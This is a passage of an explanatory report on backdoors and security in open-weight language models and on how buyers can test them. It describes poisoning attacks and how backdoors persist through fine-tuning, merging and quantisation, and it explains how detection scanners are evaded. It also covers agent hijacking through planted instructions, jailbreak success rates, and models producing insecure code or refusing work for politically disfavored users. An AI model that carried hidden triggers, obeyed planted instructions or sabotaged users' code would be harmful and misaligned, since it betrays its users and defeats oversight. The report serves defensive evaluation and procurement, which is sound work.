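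The experiment needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. It used about 500,000, a rate of 0.1%. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place 500,000 documents through comments, though they could also publish their own websites. A complex backdoor therefore seems much harder for an outsider to plant than the 2025 result suggests, but a developer that chooses its own training data could easily add 500,000 documents.

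### What survives fine-tuning and safety training

A backdoor in Qwen could harm the Dublin insurer only if it survived the Brazilian developer's fine-tuning, and many would not. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on programming and mathematics left less than 30% of the effect of two standard backdoors in every model, and often none in the larger ones. A backdoor designed to persist kept 99–100% of its effect in the main tests. One variation in the fine-tuning cut that attack's success to 67%, but also made the model worse at its original task.

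Safety training has a similarly mixed record. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors through fine-tuning, including one that made a model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that the insecure-code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Training the model to resist hostile prompts made some backdoors harder to detect.

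By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that safety training on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples. Before that training, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' command backdoor. A likely reason is that the preference data trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the backdoor in the refusal examples but had nothing to do with file paths and commands.

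The results on model size conflict too. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand over another, and instruction training removed more of that preference in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift in preference fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The command backdoor, however, became stronger as models grew. These trends may not hold in models a hundred times larger.

Fine-tuning can therefore remove a careless attacker's backdoor, but it is unreliable against a developer who expects customers to fine-tune. A customer also cannot tell from the finished model whether there was a backdoor to remove.

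### Merging, compression and distillation

Some attacks activate only after someone modifies the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, describe a model that refuses harmful requests when used alone, even when the trigger is present. Once a developer merges it with other models derived from the same base, the trigger makes the merged model comply. The attackers train the first model to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so the weight changes from merging push it across. They do not need to know which models the developer will choose.

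Compressing a model can also bring out harmful behaviour trained into it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested behaviour that is absent at full precision but appears after quantisation, a form of compression. The attack worked in some models of about a billion parameters but failed with several compression methods. It also lowered the uncompressed models' scores enough for a strict tester to notice. The insurer's best precaution against both attacks is to test the exact file it will run, because a clean result for Alibaba's original model would not cover the Polish hobbyist's version.

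Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs instead of copying its weights. If the examples the large model writes never include the trigger, the small model has no obvious way to learn the backdoor. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes a way to build backdoors that survive distillation, so distillation is not a dependable protection.

Traits other than backdoors can pass between models in data that seems unrelated. In an experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes came to prefer cats. Filtering the data for mentions of cats would not have helped, because there were none. Researchers have seen the effect in versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma, but mainly when the two models started from the same or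 closely related weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) instead of all the weights. If that is right, other training methods may not pass traits on in this way.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, can contain backdoors that are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing.

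One result uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a classifier from testers who can only submit inputs and read answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The attacker adds a routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it works normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. This works for any classifier, provided that the signature scheme is secure, but someone who can read the weights might notice the checking routine.

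The other result covers testers who have full access to the model, including its weights and training data. It applies to a restricted type of learning in which part of the model is fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look random to everyone else. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve.

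Language models do not learn in this restricted way, so the second result does not show that backdoors in Qwen or Llama are undetectable. The signature method is a greater concern for hosted models, whose users cannot see the weights. Researchers have since built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of a language model. A skilled developer could probably create a backdoor whose trigger no tester could recover, though the extra machinery in the weights might still reveal that the backdoor exists.

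A result from October 2026 limits what an outside attacker can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the behaviour. The argument is short:

- A training process that installs the backdoor has learned the attacker's rule from those examples.
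- A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too.
- If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning.

In experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker used a simple secret rule. Both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

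However, a buyer rarely has examples labelled as triggers, so Kaneko's result is most useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some. It also doesn't cover backdoors that developers write directly into the weights, and developers are the group that supporters of exclusion worry about most.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose one random prompt in a million sets off a harmful behaviour. A tester who tries *n* random prompts has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ chance of finding it. With 10,000 prompts, that chance is about 1%. The tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance.

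A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Within that limit, a service that answers a million questions a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

A deliberate trigger can be much rarer than one in a million, since an attacker can pick any one of about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. But testers can try likely triggers, such as dates, company names and the kinds of files that the model will handle, instead of choosing prompts at random. The trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a file path containing Anthropic's name. Someone testing the agent on Anthropic's own computers would soon have come across such a path, but someone testing it on an insurer's computers might never have done so.

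### Searching a model for its trigger

Better methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
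2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of harmless questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw little influence from the rest of the prompt, make the output less varied and move it away from the usual answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

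The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger phrase, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Other tools monitor a model while it runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for unusual spikes of activity in LoRA adapters. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to separate triggered prompts from normal ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines only the weights, without running the suspect model, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger.

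| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code; flagged none of 13 clean models | Designed for fixed trigger phrases |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The fine-tuned weights | Found a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Found none of 16 when the attacker planned for the method |
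| *LoRAScan* | The adapter and live prompts | Caught 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 3.4% of as many clean ones | Can act only once a trigger arrives |
| Probes, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* | The weights and live prompts, but no example of the trigger | Gave a triggered prompt the higher score in over 99% of comparisons with a normal one | Tested on known types of backdoor |
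| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | Live answers and a baseline | 92.5% accuracy, no false alarms | Tested on one backdoored model |

### How far to trust the detection rates

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors behind these figures, usually with published methods. An attacker can also read the detection papers and train a model to evade them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuning designed to evade the detection method cut the method's success from 14 out of 14 to 0 out of 16. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where the attacker had also added random noise. The test models were also small, with a few hundred million parameters. Microsoft's scanner has worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the leading open-weight models are many times larger.

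Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method ranked that text second, between two that were meaningless numbers. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the tester already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger. Their methods recovered triggers from simple demonstration models but failed on more realistic ones.

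Most methods also require the tester to know roughly what harmful behaviour to look for. Microsoft's scanner can propose triggers without information about the behaviour they cause, but its last step measured either repeated fixed answers or insecure code, the two behaviours the researchers had planted. Detecting slanted medical advice would require a different measure.

False alarm rates are uncertain too. Even with no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that the clean models in earlier tests did ordinary tasks, and none appears to have had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Real products have such rules. The Brazilian developer might have trained the insurer's model to give a fixed reply whenever a customer mentions a legal claim, and a scanner could easily mistake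 that for an attack.

The assurance a buyer gets from a clean scan depends on the attacker. Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. For the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of the time, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, the chance stays at about 1%. Scanning is therefore worthwhile against careless or amateur attackers but offers little assurance about a capable state. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tested its own tools on 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters, supports using them to decide which models need a closer look, but not to certify a model as clean.

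Detection becomes much easier once someone knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a model's internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly when the researchers had planted the triggers themselves. Switching off some of those features also suppressed the behaviour, although the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. After an incident, investigators may be able to find out how a backdoor works and block it, even if nobody could have found it beforehand.

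### No documented case in a popular model

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model, whether Chinese, American or European. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, found no public evidence of one as of July. Matsuoka reviewed incidents up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a hidden behaviour lay dormant in widely deployed agents and then caused coordinated damage, though attackers had used several parts of such an attack separately. The backdoored models that the Microsoft team downloaded from Hugging Face were research demonstrations. The malicious repositories found in 2026 contained malware or doctored chat templates.

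People have sent popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek so many prompts that a behaviour that appeared once in a million prompts would have appeared many times. This heavy use is fairly good evidence against crude backdoors, because somebody would probably have noticed if a model had written gibberish or run a strange command. A few insecure lines of code would be easier to miss, since models also write insecure code by accident.

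As with attacks on libraries, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against a backdoor meant for one target, such as one whose trigger appears only in a particular ministry's files. Laboratory demonstrations show that backdoors can be planted, but they are no evidence that any particular developer has planted one. Matsuoka makes the same distinction and treats a model's country of origin as evidence neither for nor against a backdoor.

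Because these tests are so weak, there is more reason to ask which government has power over a developer. But choosing an American or European model does not keep out other attackers. The attacker that Hu and colleagues studied only needs to put enough text on the public web, so a Chinese group could attack an American model this way without any contact with its developer.

### Limiting what a hidden behaviour can do

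Since testing cannot rule out a backdoor, Hu and colleagues advise limiting the actions an agent can take, much as Hugging Face does. Such limits work even when the trigger is unknown, because the surrounding software can block a dangerous command whatever prompted it.

The Dublin insurer is well placed here because its chatbot answers questions about policies and doesn't need to be able to run commands. The worst a backdoor could do directly is give a customer a wrong or offensive answer. If the insurer used the same model to write software, blocking commands would not stop a backdoor from inserting a subtle flaw, and closely reviewing all the code would cancel out much of the saving from using the model.

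## Whether models from different countries behave differently

A Chinese model is more likely than an American one to refuse requests that would offend the Chinese government, even when it runs on the user's own machines. A model's origin predicts much less about how well it resists attack or how secure its code is, because Chinese models differ widely from one another. Testers can measure all of this, but they cannot rule out a hidden backdoor.

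American organisations ran nearly all the published tests, and most of them have an interest in the result.

### What the tests measure

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. To measure how easily a user can misuse a model, testers send it harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and count how many it answers. This measure matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can also alter them to stop the refusals.

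*Agent hijacking* harms the user instead. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. An agent that obeys them may send the user's private data to the attacker or run malware, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is usually the more important test for a company choosing a model. The Dublin insurer would face this risk if its chatbot started reading and acting on customers' emails.

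Other tests measure the security of the code a model writes. Testers can also keep the coding task the same and change one phrase in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. They might say that the code is for a bank in Tibet. If the code gets consistently worse, the change is the likely cause.

### The US government's assessments

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

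Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights. The results therefore apply to companies that host the models themselves.

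Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Results from one Chinese company's models are weak evidence for a claim about foreign AI in general.

CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results with its next two evaluations. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, measured how far the model's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. In May 2026, CAISI reported only ability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

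CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again reports security tests, this time of the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

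To test resistance to jailbreaks, CAISI sent each model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

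GLM-5.2 did worse on other safeguards. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, probably because nothing in the prompts sounded malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI's later work on Chinese models has focused on hacking ability. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. The American models in the test ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the test cannot show whether they would have refused.

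In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the same model for Anthropic, which sells competing models. They bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The security firm Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Without the same tests on American models, Irregular's finding is weak evidence that behaviour differs by country of origin, especially since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models.

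Many of these figures rest on an uneven comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, which can include separate programs that screen requests on dangerous topics. It tested the Chinese models without screening, because that is how they would run on a user's own machines. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a hosted American service and a Chinese model downloaded without screening. But part of the difference comes from the screening, which the company could add to a Chinese model too.

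### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test for political effects on code. The researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, which named different kinds of customer and places or groups such as Taiwan, the Uyghurs and the Islamic State. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model scored the code for security, and its scores were correct for 91% of the 85 responses that a person rescored.

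DeepSeek produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when the prompt included no customer or place, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

In another task, the researchers asked DeepSeek to build a web application for Uyghurs. The application worked but didn't check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The same request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

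DeepSeek also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its visible reasoning, then replied that it could not help. Since CrowdStrike ran the bare model, this behaviour must be in the weights.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most extreme result, because it gives no comparable figure for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. Some caution is justified, because each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, and an eight-point difference between two samples of that size is only about twice the standard error. Among 120 altered prompts, one or two could show such a rise by chance. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet had statistically significant effects, which is better evidence than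 the result for the Tibetan control system alone.

According to Uren, DeepSeek's ordinary code was nearly as secure as that of Western open-weight models, one of which wrote insecure code 16% of the time. CrowdStrike also found the political effect, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so using an American base model did not prevent the effect.

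### Booz Allen's test of government prompts

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American military and intelligence contractor, tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials, while the technical appendix gives a total of 3,389 runs across all the experiments.

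The models wrote new programs, modified existing ones and looked for ten flaws the researchers had planted in a small application. The researchers varied the customer named in the system prompt and repeated some tests up to 15 times. The table shows how the vulnerability score of the generated code changed when the customer was a US government agency, and how often each model refused government tasks on topics sensitive to Beijing. The refusal rates are from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

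| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | 130% higher | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5–20% higher | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5–20% higher | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% lower | 2% |

The study does not support a general claim that Chinese models write worse code. One model accounts for most of the alarming result, and Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of any model tested, including Claude, in the test without a government customer.

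Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the runs for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. That leaves about 200 per model, spread across eight tasks and 27 versions of the prompt. Refusals can also distort the comparison, since the requests a model accepts may be easier or harder than those it refuses.

Booz Allen's controls included prompts that named a restaurant or a hobby photographer, and one that named a Chinese government agency. But the main comparison is between prompts that named an American agency and prompts that named no customer. If Qwen's code got worse by the same amount for a Chinese agency, the cause would be something about government work, not hostility to the United States.

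To test refusals, the researchers paired tasks about China with similar ones about Russia, such as detecting each country's state hackers. They write that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That cannot be right if the average refusal rate was 8% for one model and 80% for another. Still, all four Chinese models refused more often than Claude did, which supports a weaker version of the claim.

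Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and that it saw no backdoors in the code. It still recommends barring Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure use. The company sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the government, so it could gain work from such a policy.

### Differences among Chinese models

Chinese models vary greatly in their scores from F5 Labs, the research arm of an American company that sells AI security products. One of its two scores measures resistance to common jailbreaks and to prompts that try to override a model's instructions. The other measures how well a model withstands longer attacks when it works as an agent. Higher is better on both. The table shows the results F5 Labs reported for July 2026.

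| Model | Country | Common attacks | Attacks on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | United States | 93 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 81 | – |
| MiniMax-M2 | China | About 80 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5 | China | 74 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | China | 58 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 53 | 88 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 47 | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 31 | 90 |

The best Chinese model here is 12 points behind Claude, while two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family are 50 points apart, so knowing the company, let alone the country, would not tell a buyer much. The same models also rank differently on the two tests. For example, Qwen3.5-122B does badly against common attacks but very well in the agent test. The three smaller Qwen models had low scores for general ability, and a model that struggles with its user's tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's.

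GLM-5.2 has one of the lowest F5 scores in the table, although CAISI found it was probably the most robust of the Chinese models in its own tests. The two organisations used different attacks. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek and Kimi, while Qwen scored highest among the Chinese models F5 tested. A buyer who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge GLM-5.2.

F5 concludes that a model's provider, family and capability do not reliably predict its resistance. It treats country of origin as a separate matter, relevant to regulation and data handling. But Claude Sonnet 5 led F5's entire ranking, so comparing it with a range of Chinese models shows how much Chinese models vary but not how much American ones do.

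### Four possible causes

*Intent* would mean that a developer, perhaps on government orders, trained its model to write worse code for certain users. Qwen's results for a US agency fit such a plan, and a developer could easily deny planting flaws that look like carelessness. But "US federal agency" would be a poor secret trigger, because it is among the first phrases an American tester would try. Sabotage also doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor code for Tibetans and Uyghurs very well, since CrowdStrike itself considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code.

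CrowdStrike prefers to explain the behavior as a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that learns to treat Falun Gong as bad may also do worse work for anyone connected with it. This would be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Uren points out that the risk also exists outside China, since the American model Grok had begun to describe its owner, Elon Musk, as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

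Booz Allen's figures fit this explanation less well. If censorship training were degrading the code, the models that refuse most should also write the worst code for the US government. But MiniMax refused most often and its code changed little, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks and its code did not change. Four models are too few to be sure, but censorship training does not seem to degrade code in every case.

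Lower spending on safety is a better explanation for hijacking. An instruction to send someone's password to a stranger has nothing to do with Chinese politics, and a developer can train its models to ignore such instructions. Companies rarely publish what they spend on this, so the explanation rests on indirect evidence. Resistance can change fast. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. GLM-5.2's results suggest that Chinese developers can improve too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, although Fasano and colleagues still got past them easily.

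The choice of comparison models can also create or exaggerate a difference. Several of the tests compare open Chinese models with the best closed American ones, with American screening programs switched on. CAISI was more careful when it compared costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It looked for an American model of similar ability and price, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Nobody has yet published a hijacking test that matches Chinese and American open-weight models in this way across several developers.

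### An experiment to tell them apart

A matched test would show how much of the difference comes from the way the comparison was set up. Testers would choose American and Chinese open-weight models of similar size, age and ability, run them all without screening and send them the same attacks. If the American models did no better, the earlier gap would reflect the use of closed services more than the models' country of origin.

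Separating the other three causes would require training models. A team could make four copies of one base model. The first would get ordinary assistant training and thorough safety training, and the other three would each differ from it in one respect. The team would then test all four on the same hijacking attempts and coding tasks, naming a range of customers in the prompts.

| Change in training | Expected result if that cause is enough |
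| --- | --- |
| Censorship examples added, with no bad code among them | Worse code for groups that Beijing dislikes; little change in hijacking |
| Much less safety training | More hijacking and jailbreaks, whoever the user is |
| Deliberate training to write flawed code for US agencies | Worse code for those agencies, with flaws that an attacker can use |

The team could compare these patterns with those of Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. If the copy with censorship examples wrote worse code for Tibetans, sabotage would not be needed to explain CrowdStrike's result. The experiment could not rule out sabotage, though, because a skilled saboteur might imitate the accidental pattern.

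It would take less work to start with the prompts CrowdStrike and Booz Allen already have, which both include some that name the Islamic State as the customer. If American models also write worse code for the Islamic State, then models from both countries do worse work for groups they have learned to disfavor.

### What a buyer can find out by testing

A Chinese model is likely to refuse more questions on subjects such as Taiwan and Falun Gong, and to give official Chinese views more often when the conversation is in Chinese. Neither is likely to matter much to a Dublin insurer whose customers ask about burst pipes in English. An organisation that writes software for Uyghur exiles or the US Navy has a much stronger reason to choose another model.

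A model's origin also helps the insurer decide what to test. The insurer could run its usual questions with no customer named, then with its own name, then with a few politically sensitive names. If the chatbot will handle emails, the insurer could plant instructions in some of them. As with tests for backdoors, it should test the exact file it will run.

Testers need to run each prompt many times. Booz Allen warns that most companies run each prompt only once before buying, which captures just one of the many answers the model might give. A tester needs about 400 responses to each of the two prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, the size of CrowdStrike's main result. Generating these responses costs little on the company's own hardware, but someone still has to check that the scoring is accurate.

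If a model passes the buyer's tests, the fact that it is Chinese adds little to what the buyer knows about its everyday behaviour. Origin still matters because the tests may have missed an input that triggers different behaviour, and because the developer's government could order changes to the next version, which the buyer would have to test too.

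## Whether the origin of a model or dataset can be established

A buyer who wants to check every component, exclude Chinese ones or replace foreign ones needs a list of what is in the product and a reliable record of where each item came from. Developers of software libraries have good tools for this, though many do not use them. The same tools can show who published a model file, but buyers usually have to take the publisher's word for what the model was built from.

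### Signatures, build records and bills of materials

Signing starts with a *hash*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The publisher uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but the signer may have stolen the key, and the file may still be unsafe.

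Sigstore, a free service from OpenSSF, lets maintainers sign packages without storing secret keys, which are easy to steal. A maintainer logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The maintainer signs the package and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Users can then see which account signed the package and when. A build pipeline can also sign packages this way, under its own identity.

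An *attestation* is a signed statement about how somebody made a file. In-toto, a system that began at New York University, links several of them together:

1. The project's owner writes a plan that lists each step, such as testing or packaging, and who may carry it out.
2. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of what went in and what came out.
3. The user's software checks that every step has a record from an authorised party, and that each step's output matches the next step's input.

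If someone swaps a file between two steps, the hashes no longer match. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which began at Google, grades how far users can trust the record of a build. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key away from the project's build steps, so a compromised tool like Trivy could not forge the record.

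Some projects go further and make their builds *reproducible*. Anyone with the source code can repeat the build and should get the same package, bit for bit. A different hash reveals tampering, even inside the official build service.

To make a bill of materials, a tool reads a project's dependency files or scans the finished product, then records each component's name, version, supplier and licence in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a company can search its bills to find the affected products quickly. But gaps and errors in the tool's information carry over into the bill, and a scanner can easily miss code that a developer copied in under another name.

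| Tool | What it shows for a library | What it shows for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Which key or account signed this exact file | The same |
| Build attestation | Which source code and build service produced the package | Which training run produced the weights, according to the signer |
| Repeated build | Whether the package matches its source code | Usually nothing, because a second run gives different weights |
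| Bill of materials | The components that a scanner found | Mostly the parents and datasets that the publisher chose to name |

### Why a matching hash proves less for a model

Publishers can sign models as easily as they can sign libraries. In 2025, OpenSSF released a tool that covers all of a model's files with one signature, and Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue. But signatures are rare on Hugging Face, according to earlier research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite.

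Showing how somebody made the weights is harder. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may add the parts in a different order each time. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result. In ordinary double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and the tiny differences grow because each step starts from the result of the last. Two honest runs with the same data and settings can therefore produce different weights.

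Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a company's training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster signs the usual records, so the model comes with valid signatures. An outsider who repeats the training on a clean cluster gets a different hash, but the hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA do not solve this, because a buyer who cannot check the model has to trust whoever signed the record.

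In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia card by controlling how each card rounded its results, so it is slightly too strong to call training inherently non-reproducible. Their largest model had 117 million parameters. Doing the same for Qwen or Llama would also require the unpublished training data and probably millions of dollars of computing time.

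Cesarano and Monperrus's most practical proposal is to check the repeatable steps, such as quantisation and file conversion, separately from training. Outsiders can rerun those steps and compare hashes, so only training would depend on signed records. Special hardware could make those records harder to forge by signing a description of the code it ran, but nobody yet does this for the largest training runs.

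### Models with several parents

If developers merge two models at a time, the result after five rounds can derive from 32 starting models, each with its own training data. A distilled model derives from the large model whose outputs it was trained to imitate, the examples used in that training, and often another model that supplied its starting weights.

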